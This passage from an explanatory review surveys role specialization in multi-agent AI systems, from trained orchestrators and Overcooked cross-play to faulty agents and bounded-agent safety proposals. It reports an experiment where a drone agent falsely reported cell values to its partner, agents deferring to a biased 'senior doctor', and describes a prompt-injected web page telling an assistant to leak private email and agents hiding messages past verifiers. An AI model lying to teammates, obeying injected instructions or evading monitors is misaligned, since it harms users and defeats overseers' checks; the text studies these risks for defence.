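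Developers can steer a trained orchestrator by changing the bonuses, the limit on critical steps or the mix of training tasks. Each change should affect how readily it delegates, but none determines which roles it will create for a new request. To control that, a developer would have to restrict the orchestrator's tools or give it a fixed list of subagents to choose from.

Outsiders know little about how other companies train such systems. OpenAI's Codex manages several software agents in parallel, and Anthropic's Claude Code can create subagents. Anthropic has described sixteen copies of Claude building a compiler together. But as Zhang points out, neither company has disclosed whether it uses reinforcement learning to train the coordination itself. Their agents may have learned to delegate in training or may just be following instructions well. Moonshot has disclosed more than either, but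 it hasn't said how it changed the training for K2.6, which tripled the maximum number of subagents.

Zhang's survey divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. None of the 84 works in the survey, which runs to May 2026, described a reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. An orchestrator that can launch hundreds of subagents may therefore have learned when to start them from thousands of rewarded attempts, while when it stops depends on a step limit or the model's existing habits.

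## Roles that appear in language-model groups without joint training

Moonshot trained its orchestrator to lead a team, but developers can also put language models in a group without training them together. The models' weights then stay the same, so any new role has to come from their inputs, such as instructions, records of earlier work and each other's messages, or from differences that already existed between the models.

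Two studies from 2026 report seemingly conflicting results about such groups. In one, agents invented new roles for almost every task. In the other, they settled into steady work, and some gained lasting influence over the rest.

### A new role for every task

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran more than 25,000 synthetic office tasks, such as reviewing the security of a piece of software, with groups of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison was between four ways of organizing a group:

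- **Coordinator:** one agent gives all the others their roles, and they work in parallel.
- **Sequential:** agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks its own role or sits out.
- **Broadcast:** agents announce the roles they intend to take, read each other's announcements and then decide.
- **Shared:** agents all decide at once, with only a record of roles from earlier tasks to guide them.

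Another language model scored the results from 0.25 to 1. On tasks with several phases, Sequential groups of 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.875, and Coordinator groups of the same size averaged 0.767. Two other models showed a similar gap. In a smaller pilot, Shared groups did worst. Dochkina attributes this to agents duplicating roles because they couldn't see what the others were doing.

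Agents that could choose their roles rarely kept them. In one set of ten tasks, 16 agents used 115 different role names. Groups of eight agents produced 5,006 names in all, and Dochkina's index of role stability fell to about zero. The groups also stayed fairly flat, with the longest chain of agents depending on one another growing only from 1 to 2 as group size increased from 4 to 64.

The 5,006 figure probably overstates the variety of roles. Agents wrote the names themselves, so "API security auditor" and "API security reviewer" would count as two roles. Groups of 64 agents produced almost the same number, 5,010. If every agent had invented its own role for every task, eight times as many agents should have produced far more names, and Dochkina doesn't explain why they didn't.

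### A village that settles down

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds to see whether it would come to resemble the rural society described by the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong, in which obligations weaken with social distance. Two families had six members each, and six agents had no family.

In each round, the agents form communities based on how much they trust each other. They make speeches, propose how they and others should divide their labour among three goods, and then each decides for itself. Each community pools what its members produce and shares it out according to their preferences. In one version, all agents start with equal skills, and in the other each group is better at a different good.

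The main result is a "lock-in" score, which levelled off at 0.972 out of a maximum of 1 when agents had equal skills and at 0.985 when their skills differed. Influence also remained uneven.

As a control, Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the agents that simulate emotional reactions, moral judgement and social identity. With DeepSeek-V3, lock-in hardly changed (from 0.971 to 0.979), but the average score for authority over others fell by 70%, from 0.186 to 0.056. The removed parts were evidently responsible for much of the authority but weren't needed for steady work.

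The researchers report the same pattern for GPT-4o-mini, but most of its figures in this comparison match DeepSeek-V3's to the third decimal place. Two different models would very rarely match this closely, so the tables may contain a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose figures are distinct, had a lock-in of 0.833 with and without the social parts, and its authority score fell by 39%.

### What the lock-in score measures

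Ji and colleagues define lock-in in two ways, one of which is the cosine similarity between an agent's division of labour and its skills. The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they have the same proportions. If neither list has negative numbers, it is 0 when no position is above zero in both.

The catch is that skills depend on past labour. An agent that spends 60% of a round on one good adds 0.6 to its skill in making it. An agent that keeps repeating any division of labour will therefore approach a score of 1. For an agent that starts with a skill of 2 in each good, the scores would be:

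| Labour in every round | Score at the start | Score after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One third on each good | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60%, 20% and 20% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Everything on one good | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A complete generalist gets the highest possible score from the start. An agent that rotated through the goods, one per round, would be back at about 0.58 after 30 rounds. A score of 0.972 therefore suggests that agents kept doing what they had done before, but not that they did different things from each other.

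The other definition of lock-in compares an agent's skills with what it likes to consume. A high score would mean that agents become good at making what they want for themselves, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to division of labour. To find out whether the villagers divided the work, we would have to compare their labour directly, for example with the JSD.

The authority score has a similar problem. An agent scores high when other agents' final decisions closely match what it proposed to them, but it could achieve this by proposing what its neighbours were going to do anyway, which is easy once they do the same thing every round. An agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero by definition, so the scoring rule itself produces some of the strong link that Ji and colleagues found between making proposals and having authority.

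### Why one group changes roles and the other doesn't

Once we look at what the researchers measured, the two results conflict much less:

| | Dochkina's free-choice groups | Ji and colleagues' village |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A new task each time | The same three goods for 30 rounds |
| Built-in gain from repeating a job | None | Higher output |
| What counts as a role | The name an agent gives itself | Labour spent on each good |
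| What counts as hierarchy | The longest chain of dependence | How closely others follow an agent's proposals |

The same group can be very hierarchical by one measure and barely hierarchical by another. If 17 agents all do what one agent proposes, the chain of dependence is very short, but influence is almost as unequal as it can be.

Agents in the village also produce more if they stick to a job. An agent's output of a good is its share of labour multiplied by log(1 + skill). If it starts with a skill of 2 in each good and works full-time on one for ten rounds, its skill in that good rises to 12. Another full round then yields log(13) = 2.56 units, compared with log(3) = 1.10 for either of the other goods. The agent's prompt lists its skills, so it has good reason to continue. This resembles the insects whose thresholds fall with practice, except that the simulator stores the effect of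 experience. By contrast, a "security auditor" in Dochkina's free-choice groups loses nothing by becoming a "budget analyst" for the next task.

Another set of Dochkina's experiments supports this explanation. When agents had skill profiles that changed over time and received subtasks according to their competence, the index of role stability was 0.750 in groups of 4 and 0.906 in groups of 64. So within a single study, an accumulating record coincided with stable roles. But the method of assigning work also changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the record. Being able to look up past roles may not be enough, since agents in the Shared groups could do that too. The record probably has to affect what an agent gains or which work it receives.

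Repeated contact may also stabilize the village. Its agents meet the same neighbours for 30 rounds and rate their tie to each one from 1 to 5, which influences who joins which community. The researchers also set the family memberships and the starting ratings. Although nobody told the agents whom to follow, it is therefore not very surprising that they directed few proposals at the other family (6.9% of the total when skills were equal).

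### Seven models in one chat

Copies of one model start with the same tendencies. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) tested whether different models behave less alike in 208 runs of a group chat. In the basic version, seven models planned a fictional food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. An eighth agent ran on a retired model and produced only error messages. Each agent's system prompt contained only its own nickname and those of the others.

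Two other language models labelled all 13,786 messages. They looked for five traits, such as giving a task to another agent, agreeing with one by name, or mentioning at least two specific technologies. El Kandoussi then calculated how often each agent showed each trait and compared these profiles by cosine similarity, so a lower figure means that the agents differed more:

| Group | Average similarity |
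|---|---|
| Seven different models | 0.56 |
| The same, without the list of other agents | 0.56 |
| The same, without the agent's own nickname | 0.68 |
| The same, with real model names as nicknames | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Different models, with an empty system prompt | 0.89 |

The copies behaved much more alike than the mixed group. But different models with an empty prompt were about as similar to each other as copies were, so different weights alone weren't enough to make them behave differently. Removing only one of the two pieces of information made no statistically significant difference.

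As a control, El Kandoussi had each agent work on the project alone. Only 4.2% of these messages showed any of the five traits, compared with 64.3% in groups. El Kandoussi concludes that the behaviour comes from interaction. This is partly true by definition, because an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or give tasks to. Mentions of specific technologies are more informative, since an agent can make those alone. They appeared in 39% of messages in groups and 4% of messages from agents working alone.

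These profiles describe how agents take part in a conversation, and El Kandoussi didn't assess the quality of their plans. A model that hands out many tasks may have taken on something like a leader's role, but we can't tell from the labels whether the others carried out those tasks.

### A game that identical agents usually lose

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game in which agents need to behave differently from one another. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a number between 0 and 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

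In Riedl's example, the target is 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, so identical agents will keep switching between 5 and 6. They could win if five guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but the agents have no information about which half they belong to.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The control prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt added a persona, a short fictional biography different for each agent. The third kept the persona and also asked the agent to consider what others might guess, including whether they tended to go high or low, and to complement them.

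Riedl tested for roles by checking whether a statistical model fitted the guesses better when it allowed for lasting differences between agents. More groups showed such differences when agents had personas, and the most groups did when agents also had to think about the others. Some agents changed their guesses faster than others, but Riedl found lasting differences beyond this difference in speed.

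However, the roles didn't clearly help the groups win, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Random variation can partly substitute for roles. In preliminary tests, Riedl raised the temperature setting from 0 to 1, which makes a model's output more random, and the odds of winning rose by about 50%.

The evidence that the agents complemented each other is also less certain than the evidence that they differed. One test checked whether two agents' guesses together predicted their next guesses in a way that neither agent's did alone. About 37% of control groups passed, compared with 44% of groups with personas and only 18% of groups that had to think about other agents. On a stricter version of the test, the groups that had to think about other agents did best. The result evidently depends a lot on the statistical method.

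GPT-4.1 was far behind the best models by late 2026, and newer models may play the game differently. Among the other models Riedl tried, the small Llama 3.1 8B usually kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the group would do.

### Roles held in context and roles held in weights

An agent may become its group's security reviewer because its message history contains ten earlier reviews. In that case, deleting the history may end the role, and copying the history to another agent may create a second reviewer. If training has put the role into the agent's weights, the agent will probably still tend to review after a restart, and a developer would have to retrain or replace it to change that.

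The ranks in Chicken Coop were stored in the weights, and much of the earlier ranking remained even when untrained agents replaced four of the six original agents.

Joint training doesn't always put a particular role in an agent's weights, though. In *s³* (2026), groups of language models learn to coordinate through a shared team reward, but all agents have the same policy and none has an assigned role. After a restart, the agents would keep their learned habits of coordination but would presumably have to work out again who does what.

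Groups without joint training can also keep information outside their agents. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied groups of three agents with no context beyond the current turn. The agents could send messages and edit a shared store of text that gradually decayed, and they cooperated without being told to. Since each agent was in effect reset after every turn, anything that lasted had to pass through the messages or the store. Cooperation can continue in this way even if no agent has a lasting role.

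Objects can serve the same purpose as text. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry, describes a simulated world by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which hundreds of language-model agents, identical at the start, build lasting objects in a shared space. They coordinate by responding to what others have built, much as some insects respond to a half-finished nest. The society is compared with agents that search for solutions independently. This comparison can show whether the society is more inventive, but not whether its members have stable roles. An agent that lost its memory might find a half-built device and finish it, but so might any other agent, so the objects could let work continue without keeping each agent in the same role.

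None of these experiments on groups without joint training tested the difference directly, which would require letting roles settle, clearing the agents' memory and checking whether each agent returned to its old role. El Kandoussi's experiment comes closest, because its 21 basic runs were separate conversations and the models still differed significantly from one another in all five traits. Some of their tendencies therefore survived a fresh start, as we would expect if they came from the weights. The empty-prompt result suggests that these tendencies also need the right context to appear.

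Riedl tested part of the other half of the claim. Riedl assigned prompts to groups at random, so the prompts must have caused the differences in how often roles appeared. But the agents kept their personas throughout, and Riedl measured persistence only within a game. Dochkina's results only suggest that roles last longer when a record builds up. Ji and colleagues showed that work stayed steady for 30 rounds, but did not show what would happen if an agent lost its memory or its skills.

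Their village would be a good setting to test this, because it stores experience in more than one place. An agent that lost its message history would probably go back to its old work, since its prompt would still list a high skill in that work. Resetting the skills and keeping the history might have the opposite effect. Likewise, a developer who restarts an agent to remove an unwanted role may achieve little by clearing the conversation if a skill profile, a shared file or the other agents' messages lead the agent back to that role.

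## What happens when one specialist fails or is replaced

A developer who wants to remove an unwanted role can replace the agent instead of clearing its memory. Agents also break down, receive updates or leave a team for other reasons. The remaining members keep the habits they formed around the old agent.

### Swapping partners between teams

Suppose we train our two cooks in two separate runs. In run 1, cook A learns to load onions and cook B learns to serve. In run 2, they happen to learn the opposite roles. Both pairs make plenty of soup. But if a developer pairs A from run 1 with B from run 2, both load onions and nobody serves. The opposite pairing has two servers and nobody to load onions.

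Cross-play, which exchanges agents between training runs, measures this kind of loss. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score for two two-player teams as the average over both swaps:

cross-play = ½ [score(A₁, B₂) + score(A₂, B₁)]

If a method's average cross-play score is far below its average self-play score, its agents depend on habits that only their training partners share.

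Carroll and colleagues studied how well agents play Overcooked with human partners. They trained some agents in self-play and others in a small population where every agent practised with every other. They also trained two networks to imitate recordings of people playing together. One was the training partner for a third type of agent, and the other stood in for a human in the tests.

The self-play and population agents did very well with their training partners and much worse with the human stand-in. Agents trained with an imitator did better with the stand-in. The same pattern appeared with 60 real people, but it was weaker, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits. Practising with a few partners was evidently not enough, since the population had only three members and they all learned from each other.

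Some of the failures involved roles. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a human filled the bottom one instead, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot that never came. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

### Conventions that only partners understand

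Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game about levers. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But agents from different runs have probably settled on different levers, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can single out without having trained together. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learn this because they score more in training with a 1-point lever.

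The choice among the nine levers is as arbitrary as the choice of top agent in Chicken Coop. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, makes such choices useless during training. It maximizes the average score over random relabellings φ of the partner's world:

average over φ of score(A, φ(B))

If the computer shuffles the nine equal levers separately for each player, "always pull the third lever" no longer produces a match, so the agents learn to pull the lever with the 0.9 reward instead.

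Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give hints about colour or number. Other-Play shuffles the names of the five colours for each player, which prevents conventions that depend on a particular colour. The researchers found one such convention among self-play agents, which used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". A partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

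They trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds. The basic self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with the other agents trained by the same method. Other-Play raised the average with other agents to 15.32. Training agents to predict which of their own cards were playable, without Other-Play, raised it to 17.65. Combining the two raised it to 22.07, with almost no loss in self-play.

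Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent did well on the usual test, averaging 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds. Good cross-play within one training recipe therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well with a person.

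Replacing more of a team makes coordination harder. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents playing three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 with their training partners but 17.36 in teams drawn from three different training runs. Teams with two copies of one agent and a third agent from another run did better than teams drawn from three runs.

### How well agents work with strangers in 2026

By 2026, the best methods had almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in several games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) used language models that could write and run code. Each model had up to two hours to write a program to play the game. It could test the program only with copies of that program, but it was told to make the program work with partners that other models had written independently. The finished program then played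 without the model's help.

One of their tests was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which scores can be negative. In one of its kitchens, partners have to agree on a convention while they play. The table compares results there with the Hanabi results of Hu and colleagues:

| Game and method | With training partner | With partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, basic self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
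| Hanabi, best Other-Play version | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Overcooked V2, self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Overcooked V2, Other-Play | 121 | −3 |
| Overcooked V2, program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also worked well with each other. Some of the programs took complementary roles, noticed when a partner stopped following a convention, and switched to a new convention. An agent that can do this doesn't need a replacement partner to have exactly the same habits as the old one.

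The results depended on the goal the models were given as well as their ability. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximize the score with their own partner instead, the more capable models scored higher but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. More capable models were better at whichever kind of coordination they were told to pursue.

The models may also have found compatible strategies because they learned from similar text. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the game. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods, and the models did well in two newly designed kitchens, so memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation. But two models could still share a general sense of what a sensible cook would do, and the researchers accept that this may have helped.

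In Hanabi, an agent's score with an unfamiliar partner depends heavily on who that partner is. Chirra and colleagues tested a self-play method with a strong bonus for random behaviour, which discourages arbitrary conventions. Its agents scored 24.48 with their training partners and 24.43 with agents from other runs, but only 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players.

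Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with that last bot, and 20.25 when the model could read the conventions before writing its program. Two copies of the bot score 21.05 together. A written description of how the team works can apparently replace much of what agents would otherwise learn by training together. In self-play, the programs were still weaker than the best neural networks at Hanabi, and less capable language models wrote programs that did worse with unfamiliar partners.

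Real replacements may also come from a different developer who used the same method but wrote different code. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by varying details of the Other-Play training method, such as the network type and learning schedule. In the cooperative card game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from other versions, which was not a detectable difference. But the researchers had dropped 11 of their 22 versions for playing badly even with their training partners, and they tested only one method in one game.

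### When one member makes mistakes

Unlike a replacement, which may be competent but unfamiliar, a faulty agent keeps its place in the team and does its job badly. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each of six existing language-model systems produce errors, without telling the other agents. They then measured each team's results on programming, maths, translation and judging texts.

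They grouped the systems by structure. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical team, one agent stands above others that also talk to each other. The average fall in performance was:

| Structure | Fall with one faulty agent |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5% |
| Flat | 10.5% |
| Linear | 23.7% |

The order was the same with both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing errors. The exact sizes of the falls are less certain, because Huang and colleagues give 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams in their conclusion without explaining how these figures relate to the 5.5%.

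The type of work mattered about as much as the structure. Performance fell by 22.6% in programming but only 4.7% in translation, where a slightly worse sentence still gets most of the marks. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems did only programming, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. This difference may have made the hierarchical systems seem more resilient than they are.

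Errors from the agent that assigns the work did more damage than errors from the agent that carries it out. In a two-agent system called Camel, the team solved 25.3% of the programming problems when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3% when its assistant was. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the figures were 22.0% for a faulty product manager and 26.8% for a faulty engineer. We would expect this if control is concentrated in the agent that assigns the work. But the test had only 164 problems, so each difference amounts to seven or eight problems and may be partly due to chance.

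Teams recovered well when agents checked the work. In a linear team with an analyst, a coder and a tester, a faulty coder cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. When Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge work that looked wrong and added an inspector to correct messages, the rate rose to 75.0%. The researchers point out that agents in such systems usually run on the same model, so they can often solve problems outside their speciality. A team whose members had different abilities might not recover as easily.

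Errors occasionally improved the results. In one case, an agent made an obvious mistake, a second agent asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed an older mistake at the same time. In teams of debaters, an error sometimes broke up a repetitive discussion.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were old models by late 2026, and current models probably make different errors and fail to catch different ones. The effect of having a second agent check the work may carry over to current models better than the percentages do.

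### Does losing a specialist cost more?

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it does, but they don't isolate the effect. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. In one of the hierarchical systems, it was one of two debaters working on the same question, and a judge chose between their answers. Huang and colleagues credit this overlap for the hierarchical teams' resilience. Their comparison of team structures is therefore partly a comparison between losing a sole specialist and losing one of several agents with the same job.

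The one-pot kitchen shows why the answer depends on the kind of specialization. A lone cook makes a soup every ten minutes, or six an hour. Now suppose that one of two cooks leaves:

| Pair | Soups per hour before | After one leaves | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists who take turns at the pot | 7.5 | 6 | 20% |
| Specialists who can each do the whole job | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Specialists who know only their own part | 10 | 0 | 100% |

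The second pair loses twice as large a share of its output as the first, but both end up making six soups an hour. The specialists in the second pair lose more only because they were producing more. Specialization has made only the third pair fragile, and solo tests can identify such pairs in advance.

An experiment could separate these cases by keeping the kitchen and training method fixed. Mieczkowski and colleagues' smallest kitchen would suit this, because some seeds there seem to have produced specialists and others generalists. A researcher could remove one cook from each pair and count the soups the other makes, immediately and after further training. The second count would show how quickly a specialist can learn the missing work.

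### When each agent's goal differs slightly from the team's

A team can also fail when every member works as designed. Developers usually have a global specification of what they want from the whole team. Each agent gets only a local approximation of it, made up of its own instructions, reward and whatever it can observe. Agents can satisfy their local goals and still produce something the developers didn't want.

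In a gridworld example from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, two simulated drones explore cells worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator tells the first drone the true values of four cells. The first drone reports them to the second, which chooses a cell. The first drone then chooses from the rest. Both drones have instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own score second.

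The first drone misreported values in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. In one round, the cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and −1. The first drone reported the 1 as a 2 and the 2 as a 0. The second drone took the cell worth 1, which left the cell worth 2 for the first drone.

The pair earned 3 points in that round, the most it could have. It earned the maximum in at least three of the four rounds in this example, so a developer who watched only the team's score would have noticed nothing. The drones' goals included the team's points and their own but not honest reporting, which the developers would presumably also have wanted. In the last round, the first drone also reported a cell worth −1 as worth 1. If the second drone had chosen that cell, the team would have lost points because of the lie.

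Another of the experiments resembles Cleanup. Three agents had five rounds to divide up a three-step project, and each step needed a different agent. They knew the project would fail if any step was unclaimed. When one step was worth 5 points and the other two were worth 1 point each for the same amount of time, all three runs failed. The agents put off claiming the 1-point steps, waiting for another agent to take them.

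Local rewards can also break up a division of labour. In a simulated warehouse, a "picker" fetched items and a faster "packer" shipped them. Each agent earned 10 points for every operation and lost 0.1 points for every second it was idle. The packer often had nothing to ship. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer did some of the picker's work in nine of ten runs, but with GPT-4o-mini it stayed in its role in all ten and incurred the idle penalties.

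The researchers count this switching as a failure of role stability, but they recorded only whether it happened, not whether the warehouse shipped less. A packer that helps with picking could be useful, especially if the picker breaks down. Whether the switching is a fault depends on why the developer separated the roles. An agent that fills gaps is an advantage if the aim was speed, but if the developer wanted to keep the packer away from the shelves, labeling it a packer was not enough.

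### Deference, conformity and questions nobody asks

The drone and warehouse experiments come from *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper covering 15 risks that was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The teams got their roles from prompts, not from joint training. Most conditions had three to ten runs, so the rates are rough.

The clearest result comes from an experiment in which five agents handled a medical case one after another. The second recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines. The third played a senior doctor with strong biases and recommended the wrong treatment. The fourth audited the process, and the fifth wrote the final plan. The final plan was right in all ten runs without any remark about the senior doctor's standing. It was wrong in all ten runs where the last two agents read that this doctor was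 highly experienced, even though their instructions also mentioned that authorities can be mistaken.

All twenty runs used the same medical details, so they show how consistently the remark worked in one case but not how often it would mislead agents in general. The auditor was also supposed to check only for problems such as allergies and wrong doses, and this narrow role may have made it less likely to object to the treatment itself.

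*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that listing collective failures isn't enough, because a list doesn't show which rules of interaction produce them. The medical experiment goes further by isolating a cause. Only the remark about experience changed between the two conditions, so it must have caused the errors.

Majorities had a similar effect. In one test, seven agents collected popular coverage of a false news story, three checked specialist sources, and another summed up. Its verdict was wrong in six of ten runs. In a second test, a moderator had to choose between two repairs for a phone. It switched to the majority's answer in all four runs where it started out right and most of its advisers were wrong, and in three of the four runs where it started out wrong and most of them were right.

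Roles also suppressed an ability the underlying model had. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous request directly, but it never did so as part of a travel-booking or share-trading pipeline, across four such requests with three runs each. When asked to plan a trip to "Springfield", for example, the planning agent chose one of the many towns with that name and passed its plan on.

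When one agent split a market report among three workers, a language-model judge found duplicated work in all 18 trials, despite the clear chain of command. Duplication increased when the workers could also read the user's original request. When two workers would have been enough, the allocating agent tended to give the third overlapping work instead of leaving it idle.

### Dangerous capabilities by role

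None of the experiments described so far tested the members of a jointly trained team for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They counted soups, apples, card points and problems solved, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether joint training could concentrate a dangerous skill in one role.

That evidence suggests testing each agent in more than one setting. Watching a trained team at work could miss a dangerous skill, just as watching GPT-4o in a pipeline would have missed its ability to ask for clarification. Testing each agent only by itself could also miss a danger, because some results depend on the combination of agents. In the medical experiment, whether the last two agents chose the right treatment depended on how they regarded a colleague.

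Researchers could measure directly which agents hold a dangerous capability by giving every agent the same test for it before and after joint training, with the same tools, both alone and in its usual role. If one agent's solo score rose much more than the others', training would have concentrated the skill in that agent. If the team could pass but no agent could pass alone, the danger would come from how the agents combine their work, and removing any one of them might or might not stop it.

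## Building safe systems from limited specialists: the proposal and its critics

Joint training might accidentally concentrate a dangerous skill in one agent. Some researchers want developers to deliberately divide abilities among agents instead, so that no agent has everything it would need to do serious harm. The cases for and against this proposal both consist mostly of arguments and analogies, and only a few results test any part of either case.

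### Services instead of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating text or planning a route, rather than a single agent that can do everything. Some services would develop new services and others would coordinate existing ones, so the collection could eventually do all tasks, even though no single service could.

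Drexler argues that stronger optimization makes an AI system less dangerous when its task is bounded and it is penalized for computation and side effects, whereas many writers on AI risk assume that stronger optimization makes a system more dangerous. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because the features needed to carry them would slow it down. Similarly, he predicts that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route, since that ability would use resources without improving any translation.

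Developers could also control what each service reads, how large it is and how long it keeps information. A service can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. Independent services could check each other's work, and a monitor could track which services a system calls. A system that organizes food production would normally call services that prepare and deliver food, so a call to an unrelated service could trigger a warning.

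The racing car example shows why a specialist might lack other abilities, but not how strong cost pressure has to be to produce one. Developers have mostly built language models that translate, program and plan with the same weights, and then given them narrow jobs. Moonshot's subagents, for example, are copies of a general model even when they only search the web. Drexler's prediction therefore describes current systems poorly. But he also meant the services model as a recommendation, and developers can still choose to pay for narrow systems.

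Drexler acknowledged that people could use services to build a dangerous general agent, and he saw no clear line between services and such an agent. Services that work closely together might also start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. He expected this to be easier to prevent in a system of stable parts than in an agent that rewrites itself.

### Bounded agents and narrow interfaces

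Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, adapt this idea to agents that plan, negotiate and respond to incentives. They call an agent bounded if limits on its information, computation, authority or affordances (the tools and actions available to it) prevent it from fully achieving some set of goals. Whether an agent is bounded depends on the goals. A calculator, for example, is nearly perfect at arithmetic but can't prove a theorem.

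The type of limit matters too. Hyland and colleagues give the example of two chess programs, one that looks up moves in a table of stored positions and one that calculates ahead. More memory helps only the program with the table, and more time per move helps only the one that calculates. A developer who wants to keep an agent weak at a task therefore has to know which resource limits its performance. They leave open whether an agent whose planning is restricted could compensate by using more of another resource.

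Their main safety argument is that many harms require several abilities at once. Consider an assistant that reads private email, browses the web and sends messages. A malicious web page could contain an instruction to send the user's private email to a stranger, and the assistant might follow it. Hyland and colleagues would split the work between three agents:

- One reads the private email and writes summaries under strict rules.
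- One reads web pages inside a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't act on anything else.
- One sends messages but receives only approved content.

A verifier checks whatever passes between them. The malicious page can still mislead the agent that reads it, but that agent has no private email to leak. To leak, private information has to cross an interface, where software can record, filter or block it.

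Each interface has a contract that specifies which inputs an agent accepts, what it may return, which tools it may call and what records it must keep. If the contract requires inputs of type X to produce outputs of type Y, the verifier only has to check for Y, which is much easier than checking everything a general model might do.

A narrow interface also leaves little room for hidden messages. If the browsing agent may return only the date of an event in the next ten years, it has about 3,650 possible answers, so its reply can carry fewer than 12 bits of information. A 100-word summary can carry hundreds, but many jobs need one. Hyland and colleagues warn that an agent could hide forbidden information in a permitted message, or that a planner could slip instructions into a search query. Tight limits on message length could make this worse by encouraging agents to develop compact codes that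 people can't read.

### Finding the part that failed

When a single large model does something harmful, the cause may be hard to find among its internal calculations. In a bounded system, developers can use the records to see which agent proposed an action, which agents checked and approved it, and which carried it out. They can then repeat the run with one agent replaced or one message changed. If the failure disappears, they have found a cause and may be able to fix it without retraining everything else. Hyland and colleagues think this would also help regulators, who could certify individual parts or withdraw a permission.

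This test works best when one part is clearly at fault. Suppose a planner writes an ambiguous instruction, an executor chooses the harmful reading and a verifier lets it through. Replacing any of the three would have prevented the harm, so all three count as causes, and the test doesn't settle who is responsible. Hyland and colleagues list liability for such cases as an open problem, along with how to assign blame when privacy rules keep some records secret.

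It can also be hard to correct a group by retraining it. Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives* compares a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, with a group of AIs that does as much intellectual work. Developers can train the single system directly on a new goal. With a group, they must also work out how much each agent contributed to the result, which is called the credit assignment problem. Ngo cites Sunehag and colleagues' lazy agents as an example of this going wrong. Contracts could help by giving each agent a separate standard to meet, but only if the fault lies in an agent that broke its contract.

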